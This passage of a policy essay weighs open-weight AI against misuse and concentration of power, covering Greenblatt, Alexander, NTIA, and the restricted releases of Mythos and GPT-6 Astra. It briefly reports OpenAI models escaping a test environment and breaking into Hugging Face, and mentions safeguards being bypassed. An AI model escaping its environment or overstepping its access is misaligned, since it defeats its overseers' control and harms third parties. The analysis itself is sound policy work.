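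Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

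He also sees a benefit in waiting. Open weights are the only way for people to own an AI outright instead of using one on a company's terms, and he compares this to the difference between free yeomen and serfs. He would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks supporters of open weights deserve the chance to try.

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is still only slightly helpful. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each took four months, the warning period would last three years. The chance of no attempt in that period depends on how often people try:

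| Average rate of attempts | Warning period of 1 year | Warning period of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 years | 82% | 55% |
| One every 2 years | 61% | 22% |
| One a year | 37% | 5% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm people enough. His point about frequency is reasonable, but his point about hacking is weaker because a government could respond to hacking by improving software security without doing anything about biology.

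A bigger problem is that attacks with contagious viruses needn't become deadlier by small steps. A slightly better version of an attempt that narrowly fails and kills nobody might start a pandemic. The low median is also little comfort when the harm is heavy-tailed. In Righetti's model, one release in five becomes an epidemic, so there would be an 80% chance that the first release failed and could serve as a warning, if anyone noticed it. Few outsiders would have learned much from Aum's failed anthrax attack. In the other 20% of cases, the first release would itself be the disaster. If an epidemic killed as many people as COVID-19, the expected deaths from the first release would be 6 million, and no later ban could prevent them.

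A ban also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. If AI's usefulness to attackers doubled every four months and the government took a year to act, models that made attackers 16 times as effective would be public by the time a ban took effect. And a panicked ban could be worse for liberty than a modest early rule, because frightened legislators are more likely to give the government sweeping powers. Alexander shows that early restriction would use up a lot of political goodwill, but he doesn't weigh that against the harm from the powers a government might claim after an attack.

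### How the two judgments differ

Greenblatt's judgment depends on the size of the risk from rare, catastrophic attacks, and on openness having a large benefit to offset it. Alexander's depends on society correcting itself before such an attack happens. If Alexander is right, deaths caused by open models would soon prompt restrictions, and might never reach 100,000 a year. But if Greenblatt is right that most of the expected deaths come from pandemics, correction helps only if a smaller attack happens first.

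Alexander thinks a small early attack would lead to restrictions, while Greenblatt fears it would attract imitators. Both could happen, and the outcome would depend on whether the restrictions took effect before the imitators learned to make a virus.

Events in 2026 gave some early signs of how governments respond. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), state-affiliated hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. This is the kind of early harm Alexander predicted, but the reaction has been mild. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a White House plan to exempt cheaper open models from a voluntary review of advanced models. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI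 use* reported that officials had still not restricted Chinese models and were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use. The mild reaction is slight evidence against Alexander's expectation of a quick ban, though no single attack had shocked the public.

The Chinese developer Moonshot, however, took precautions without waiting for a disaster. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The model scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Nobody had independently checked these scores. The restricted model still outperformed its predecessor, so its release would give attackers a better tool than they had before.

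### The July 2026 letter

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had set off a dispute over open weights in July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August.

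The signatories admit that developers lose control of open weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They had a good example from that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used open ones.

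This is good evidence that open models can help defenders against hackers, but the letter doesn't discuss biology, which accounts for nearly all the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate. Its concern about concentration is also mostly commercial. The signatories want competition between suppliers but don't discuss whether open weights would make it harder for a government or a company's leaders to seize power.

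Many of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI then signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. As in his essay, he worries most about authoritarian governments, whether or not they release their models' weights. He thinks that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, but that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop terrorists. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

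Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous, because Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The statement doesn't make clear what should happen to an open model that fails a test. Developers of open models can't rely on filters and monitoring to make them safer, so holding open and closed models to the same tests could keep the most capable open models off the market without a formal ban, depending on the pass mark.

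*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests separate thresholds for access through a company's servers, commercial use and the release of weights. The rules would be stricter where a decision is harder to reverse and the danger is better demonstrated. This would let a government delay the riskiest releases without requiring every capable model to stay closed, but whoever set the thresholds would gain power over what everyone else could use. Amodei thinks effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese Communist Party, the actor he most fears will abuse AI.

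## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Greenblatt and Alexander wrote about models that anyone can download. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each developed a closed model so good at finding software flaws that they withheld its full abilities from almost all their customers.

### Who received access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and didn't plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including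 Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

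A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Vetted users could get the same model, called Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

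Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | Up to 75 |
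| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, and those applying for the second level must also show evidence of expertise. Anthropic reviews applications for the third level together with the US government. By mid-November the newest version was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as available to vetted organisations. The public could use the same underlying model, with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

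OpenAI uses a similar system, called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders need strong AI before attackers use it at scale. Daybreak's Blue level removes some of the filters that block defensive work, and its Red level offers models trained for security research. In OpenAI's own test, its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

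On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely with strong safeguards, but to offer its most advanced abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. By November, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company was offering $1 billion in subsidised access to defenders such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

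### What a delay is worth

Restricting a model's release keeps its capabilities from attackers only until they can get them elsewhere, and one likely source is an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

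The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer simulations of that kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

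Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly found that open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The lag was longer for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

Adding 4 to 7 months to the announcement of Mythos gives a date between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. Mythos may therefore have had a longer lead than average.

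The lead could also end early if attackers stole the model, got past a rival's safeguards, or posed as defenders. VKTR carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch.

Even a secure delay reduces harm only if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws, and each one that remains open causes $1 million of expected damage a month once attackers have a similar model. Defenders get the model six months before attackers do. After attackers catch up, defenders repair 100 flaws a month until none are left. The total damage depends on how many they repaired during the delay:

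| Repairs per month during the delay | Flaws left when attackers catch up | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $5 billion |
| 20 | 880 | $3.9 billion |
| 100 | 400 | $0.8 billion |

If defenders repair nothing during the delay, the restriction only postpones the $5 billion of damage. If they make 100 repairs a month, shortening the delay from six months to four would leave 600 flaws and more than double the damage, to $1.8 billion. The narrowing gap that AISI measured could therefore make restriction much less valuable, unless defenders work faster.

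Defenders have used the time to find flaws. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic thought the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and repairing them. OpenAI's figures for open-source software suggest the same. By November, its project had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 patches, equal to about a quarter of the issues, though some of the remaining issues may have been false alarms. Users also have to install an accepted patch before it protects them.

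Access is still limited compared with the need. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A small company that runs old software benefits if Microsoft fixes a product the company uses, but benefits little if the vulnerability is in code that only the company maintains.

### Who chooses the defenders

While the delay lasts, a few organisations can find weaknesses in other people's systems that the owners can't easily find. Each ability may become common within months, but a company that keeps producing better models can hold some exclusive ability indefinitely. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A bank that isn't chosen may be easier to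 attack than a rival that is, and a country outside the programme may depend on an American company to protect its power grid.

This bears on exclusive access, one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A small group might need fewer accomplices if AI helped it disrupt communications or government networks at a decisive moment. Glasswing makes that harder by helping the operators of these networks repair them before the capability spreads. It also builds relationships between AI companies and those operators, which could help in an emergency. But it leaves Anthropic to judge which infrastructure is important and whom to trust, without agreed public criteria or democratic control. People planning a coup would have a strong reason to infiltrate or pressure a company in that position.

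This is a reason to raise estimates of coup risk, but probably not by much. Shutting down a network doesn't give anyone control of a country. Hacking an army's autonomous weapons is more alarming, but it is possible only if the army relies on such weapons. The company's own leaders and engineers would have the model even if no customer did. Sharing it with vetted outsiders, much as Davidson and colleagues suggest, makes these insiders less dominant.

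In June, the US government was able to shut down a widely used AI product without publicly justifying the decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The government's letter cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic believed the reason was a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases but argued that this order didn't follow a transparent or fair process, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

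Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to this kind of control in general. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he thinks the attempt to prevent this is creating a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who can do advanced research and what they can study. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly make the company's model give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

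He also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so he wants more of the best researchers to be able to study the strongest systems. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large-scale computing and access to the most advanced models. He doesn't support openness at all costs, and he admits that the commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies.

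The argument about finding mistakes is strong for accidents and hidden defects, including secret loyalties. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist with a capable model intends the harm, and there is no mistake for a colleague to correct. A commons with access to models like Mythos would also need rules about whom to admit, so users would still need permission, though from different people. That could still be an improvement if those people answered to the public and had no competing product to sell.

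*Balance of terror*, an Open Forum essay by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, defends limits on access. Wroe argues that the alternative to unrestricted distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and that it doesn't have to be authoritarian concentration. He is right that unrestricted distribution and authoritarian concentration aren't the only choices. But an elected government gave the order in June, so elections alone don't guarantee the kind of process he wants. Rules about evidence, deadlines and appeals would help.

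### Harm so far

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about misuse by many actors, though less than the headlines suggest. In October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. *The Hackening*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites an Amazon report that attackers were trying to exploit the problem four days before its public disclosure. This suggests that defenders can't count on finding a flaw first, but it doesn't establish that the attackers had used AI.

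Several governments took websites offline to repair them. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports research showing that AI had helped double the number of flaws discovered from a year earlier. The experts it quotes agreed that defenders had less time, but disagreed about whether successful attacks would surge. One of them, the software developer Daniel Stenberg, thought the flaws AI finds are often too exotic for criminals to exploit easily.

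In November, failures at Microsoft, several banks, the American air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA) raised fears of a wave of AI attacks. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth, who warned that attackers can now find and exploit flaws much faster than companies can fix them. But she said that what she was hearing fitted the official explanation that faulty updates had caused most of the failures. enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, says that US authorities had no evidence of malicious attacks. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), officials had publicly linked only the NSA failure to AI. That failure happened while the agency was repairing a flaw that researchers had found with AI's help.

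These failures are a downside of a hurried defence that the example with 1,000 flaws left out. If each patch has a small chance of breaking something important, making more patches a month isn't always better. A longer delay would let defenders test their patches more carefully.

We can't tell from this record whether restriction prevented a disaster. Attacks might have been much worse if Anthropic had released Mythos without safeguards in April, or Fable's safeguards might have been enough from the start. We can also learn almost nothing from the record about biological attacks.

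There is even less direct evidence about abuse by a powerful few, with no publicly known case of a company or government using Mythos or Astra to seize or keep power. The June order and Anthropic's policy on competitors show that a few people can withdraw or weaken a capability others depend on, but neither is evidence of an attempt to seize power. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because someone who used such a model to spy on opponents would try to keep it secret.

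The July break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence for either risk, because no criminal was using OpenAI's agents and no executive was trying to gain power. Limits on public access would not have prevented it, since OpenAI had not yet released the agents.

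## Government assessments of open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves who could use the full versions of Mythos and Astra. Governments have had to decide whether a developer may instead give a powerful model to everyone. The main American study of that question is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. The report advised the government to watch open-weight models closely but not to restrict them yet.

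### NTIA's mandate and its test

President Biden requested the study in an executive order of October 2023. The order was about "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily be made, good at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The list was open-ended but didn't mention helping someone seize or keep power. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

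NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Open models must pose more of the risk than closed models do, and more than other technologies, such as search engines or smaller AI models. If the question is whether to restrict weights, future open models must also add to the risk from those already released. Benefits must meet the same conditions. At one point, NTIA uses Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk word for word.

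The third comparison makes sense because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that haven't been released. But it also makes the test very hard to pass in time, because researchers mostly study models that are already available. NTIA admits that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model had been released.

The first comparison could also produce an odd result, because an open model's marginal risk is zero if a closed model's safeguards are so weak that it helps terrorists just as much. NTIA anticipates this and says that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

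### What NTIA weighed

In 2024 NTIA believed that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or improved their multi-step reasoning. It also doubted that information was the main obstacle, since an attacker still needs the skill and equipment to produce the pathogen or chemical. The later laboratory trial with beginners supports that doubt. But NTIA's assessment of existing models was soon out of date, because within a year Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help significantly.

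NTIA was less sure about cyberattacks. Hackers can adapt an open model far more cheaply than they can train their own, and perhaps more easily than they can bypass a closed model's safeguards. NTIA expected the biggest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deceptions. Writing almost two years before Mythos, it called the overall marginal risk unclear, because attackers already had free tools for finding flaws and defenders could use the same models.

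NTIA found a clear marginal risk in one area, the creation of sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented. Open models make these images so cheap to produce that the volume could overwhelm police and online platforms. But the models used to make them were well below the size the executive order covered, so restricting large models would not have reduced this risk.

NTIA weighed the risks of open weights against their benefits for research, innovation and competition. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to copy, which favours a few large companies. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights let a start-up build a product without paying a large developer or worrying that a competing developer will cut off its access. They also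 let a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another company.

NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition between the most advanced developers, because computing power and other resources would still be scarce. Open weights might even give a false impression of competition, since a large company can release a model to make its own technology the standard and then benefit from improvements that outsiders make for free.

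NTIA expected openness to change least at the frontier, where the companies best placed to abuse AI operate. This weakens the case for open weights as a protection against abuse by a powerful few.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, finding that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

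It also thought an immediate ban would do damage. Outside researchers would lose models they need for safety work, and the government would lose much of the evidence it needed to judge the risks. Developers might move abroad, and a ban would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech.

NTIA (2024) announced its report on open-weight models under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The headline is more enthusiastic than the report, which warns that promoting openness without preparing for the risks could make many of them worse.

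Monitoring is useful only if the government can act in time. NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway". If officials need three months to test a new closed model and nine months to adopt a rule, but open models catch up in six months, the rule arrives six months late. AISI's more recent estimate of the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, so a government that followed NTIA's advice today would need to write its rules in advance and let a closed model's test results trigger them. NTIA conceded that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

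### What would have justified a restriction

NTIA would consider intervening when a risk crossed a threshold set in advance, "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It didn't set any thresholds, but it gave an example of how an agency might do so for weapons. The agency would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with AI's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. The answers lead to a list of measures to consider:

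| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
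| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to certain kinds of closed models. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy. "Fine-tuning" means controls on customers who want to further train a closed model, for example on biological data.

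The table shows when NTIA might accept better control of materials as a substitute for control of models. If AI let someone with a relevant master's degree make a weapon from lightly regulated materials, the agency would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it regulated the materials heavily, it would no longer need to do anything about the models. But if someone with only a bachelor's degree could make the weapon even with heavily regulated materials, restricting models would be the only measure left.

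If Amodei is right about how much models without safeguards could soon help science graduates, the second column applies, and restricting models would be an option even if the government controlled the materials well. The trial of mid-2025 models gives less reason to think he is right.

NTIA offers the table only as an illustration and leaves real thresholds to specialists. Still, the table is a poor measure of expected harm because it omits how many people in each group would want to attack and how many deaths a successful attack would cause. It also omits the harm that a restriction might do. NTIA says elsewhere that an agency should consider the benefits of open models when it sets its thresholds, but it mostly means economic and scientific benefits.

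### Two views of the burden of proof

Researchers had already disagreed about how much evidence a restriction needs. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-source AI had done more good than harm so far, but expected that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness will favour attackers more as AI models improve. Their case depends on a difference between AI and ordinary software. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found it anyway, many people can help write a repair, the repair normally works, and automatic updates spread it. Dangerous behaviour in an AI model is harder to repair because nobody fully understands how the model works. Malicious users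 also have no reason to install an update, so a terrorist who has an old version without safeguards will keep using it.

They also think the cost of computing is weak protection. They estimate that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs to find one flaw in a power grid's software may not need many hours. (Today's largest open models cost far more to run.)

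Kapoor and colleagues included this paper's discussion of cyberattacks among the six studies they found incomplete. They judged that it didn't establish how much risk already existed or provide evidence that open models would add to it. They say such gaps don't make a study wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. Some of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the gaps exist regardless of those affiliations.

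The two groups disagree mainly about what to do before a model's dangers are known. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess those dangers thoroughly before releasing the model, because a release can't be undone. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that a model adds to existing dangers before anyone treats it as a special threat.

Weak evidence doesn't settle whether it is better to release a model immediately or test it first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would enable attacks that kill 1,000 people, and a year of testing would reveal whether it would. The delay would slow medical research, resulting in 50 deaths. Immediate release would result in 100 expected deaths, so testing is better. If the chance of attacks is 2%, immediate release would result in only 20 expected deaths, so it is better. In 2024 an honest expert could have defended either probability.

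NTIA agreed with Seger and colleagues that releasing model weights is irreversible. But its policy let developers keep releasing them while the government gathered evidence, which was closer to the position of Kapoor and colleagues.

### Official positions since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) included a section called "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" in its part on accelerating innovation. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models. This is close to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered but not chosen.

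FedScoop (2025) quotes the central aim of the White House's AI Action Plan, which is for America to have "leading open models founded on American values". The administration thinks open models might become a standard for businesses and researchers around the world, which would give the models "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) calls some of this support unexpected, because members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the plan also tells federal agencies to work with universities and other researchers on developing, adopting and evaluating AI.

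American policy toward open-weight models stayed permissive through November 2026. Cheaper open models were due to be exempt from White House review, and there were no restrictions on Chinese ones.

Kapoor and colleagues describe open models as partially exempt from the European Union's AI Act. Article 53 normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

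The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Whether the model's weights are open or closed, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

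This isn't a ban on open weights, but a strict regulator could keep the most dangerous open models off the market, while a lenient one could accept tests done before release. The same is true of the tests Amodei proposes.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, says that open weights help researchers and smaller organisations but also add to the risk of misuse. The report doesn't recommend a policy. Like NTIA, it leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept.

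### Concentration as a political danger

These official texts discuss AI concentration mainly as a market problem. In its summary, NTIA praises open models because they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". The 2025 International AI Safety Report had a section on market concentration, but it focused mainly on the risk that banks, hospitals and other important services could all depend on the same few models and fail together. The systemic risks chapter in the 2026 edition is about jobs and human autonomy.

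There are exceptions. NTIA mentions the danger of "centralized cultural power" if everyone relies on the same few models. It hopes that American open models will spread democratic values, though it says this isn't guaranteed. It also wants the United States and its allies to ensure that open models support freedom "rather than autocracy and oppression". These remarks are brief, and none leads to a threshold or a policy.

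NTIA says much more about the danger that foreign governments will use American weights. It warns that rival states could use them for intelligence, weapons coordination and drone swarms, and so get around American limits on chip exports. Seger and colleagues include surveillance and population control among the possible misuses of open models, and think authoritarian governments are the most likely to use AI this way. Both works therefore give fear of powerful states as a reason to keep weights closed. NTIA doesn't weigh the possibility that an American president or company could use a closed model to seize power.

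The Action Plan does address one kind of domestic political power. The section before the one on open weights, "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", recommends that the government buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias. This could discourage a company from using its model to push its own politics. But it also lets the government decide what counts as bias, and a government trying to stay in power could abuse that.

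Kapoor and colleagues argue that a closed model's developer has sole control over what the model will and won't say, much as social media companies decide what their users may post. With open weights, other people can make different choices. The political benefit is real but limited. A newspaper could run a model that criticises the government, but that wouldn't stop the army from obeying an illegal order.

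EU law goes furthest in restricting governments' own use of AI. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harm to democratic processes. The Act also bans some social scoring and limits police use of live facial recognition in public places. But it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption covers many of the systems that would be most useful in a coup.

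Seger and colleagues give the fullest treatment of who should control AI. They distinguish four meanings of democratising it: letting more people develop AI, use it, share in its profits, or help decide how to govern it. They think open weights help most with development and least with governance. Publishing a model gives ordinary citizens little say in what a frontier company builds next. To give citizens more say, they look to regulation by democratic governments, citizens' deliberation, and companies with democratically chosen boards.

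Seger and colleagues are right that open weights are a poor substitute for democratic control, but their alternatives need the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. For example, they would let trusted researchers study closed models, though they recognise that companies might favour researchers who suit their interests. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but a government intent on abuse could appoint its own people to that body. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep studying it without anyone's permission.

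Treating concentration as a market problem can also change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose releasing a model would cause 300 expected deaths through misuse and bring economic and scientific benefits worth 200 lives. The release looks harmful. If it would also prevent domestic abuses of power as bad as 150 deaths, the benefits rise to 350 and the release looks worthwhile. But if it would also help foreign dictatorships do harm as bad as 100 deaths, the benefits fall to 250 and the release looks harmful again. NTIA discusses the help to foreign governments at length but almost ignores the protection against domestic abuse, which biases its analysis towards restriction. That protection may be small, though, if NTIA is right that open weights barely affect the frontier.

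Market measures are also a poor guide to political danger. If five AI companies competed to sell surveillance systems to the same government, prices would fall, but the government's critics would be no safer. A single dominant company overseen by independent courts and a watchful legislature might overcharge its customers without threatening anyone's freedom.

The government could restrict models by deciding which abilities developers may offer, "in what form, and to whom", a phrase NTIA quotes when discussing limits on access. This could keep a dangerous model from terrorists, but it would also give officials the kind of power the US government used in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. NTIA lists slower research and possible conflict with the First Amendment among the drawbacks of restriction, but not the risk that officials would use the power against their opponents.

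NTIA's own method could correct much of this. NTIA recommends that the government keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones, with warning signs, thresholds and planned responses for each. An agency could add the risk of an AI-enabled coup. The warning signs could include the share of an army's autonomous weapons that run on a single company's model, and whether outside auditors can inspect that model for secret loyalties. If the share passed a threshold, the government could require the army to use a second supplier and let auditors inspect the model, without requiring anyone to publish the weights.

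## How the answer changes with severity, reversibility and the number of actors

An agency that added coups to NTIA's list of risks would still need a way to compare a coup with an epidemic. A simple model helps if every input is visible and easy to change.

The yearly expected harm from misuse by many actors is the amount AI adds to the yearly chance of an attack, multiplied by the average deaths per attack. For abuse by a powerful few, it is the yearly chance that someone seizes power with AI, multiplied by the deaths per year of rule and the expected years of rule. Both figures include all deaths that result from an attack or seizure of power in a given year, even those decades later.

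*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from misuse in much the same way, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. It found the evidence on biological attacks too limited to justify a common danger threshold for AI companies. There is even less evidence on seizures of power, so all the inputs below are illustrative.

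### The break-even point

The survey by Williams and colleagues suggests an added chance of 1.2 percentage points a year, and Righetti's report implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

- Misuse: 1.2% × 1.4 million = 16,800 expected deaths a year

(The two inputs don't quite match, because the survey counted only epidemics that kill over 100,000 people, while Righetti's average includes smaller ones.)

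On the other side, take a regime that kills 1 million people a year. That is close to the Soviet Union's average in Rummel's count, 62 million deaths in about 70 years. With a 0.01% yearly chance that such a regime seizes power:

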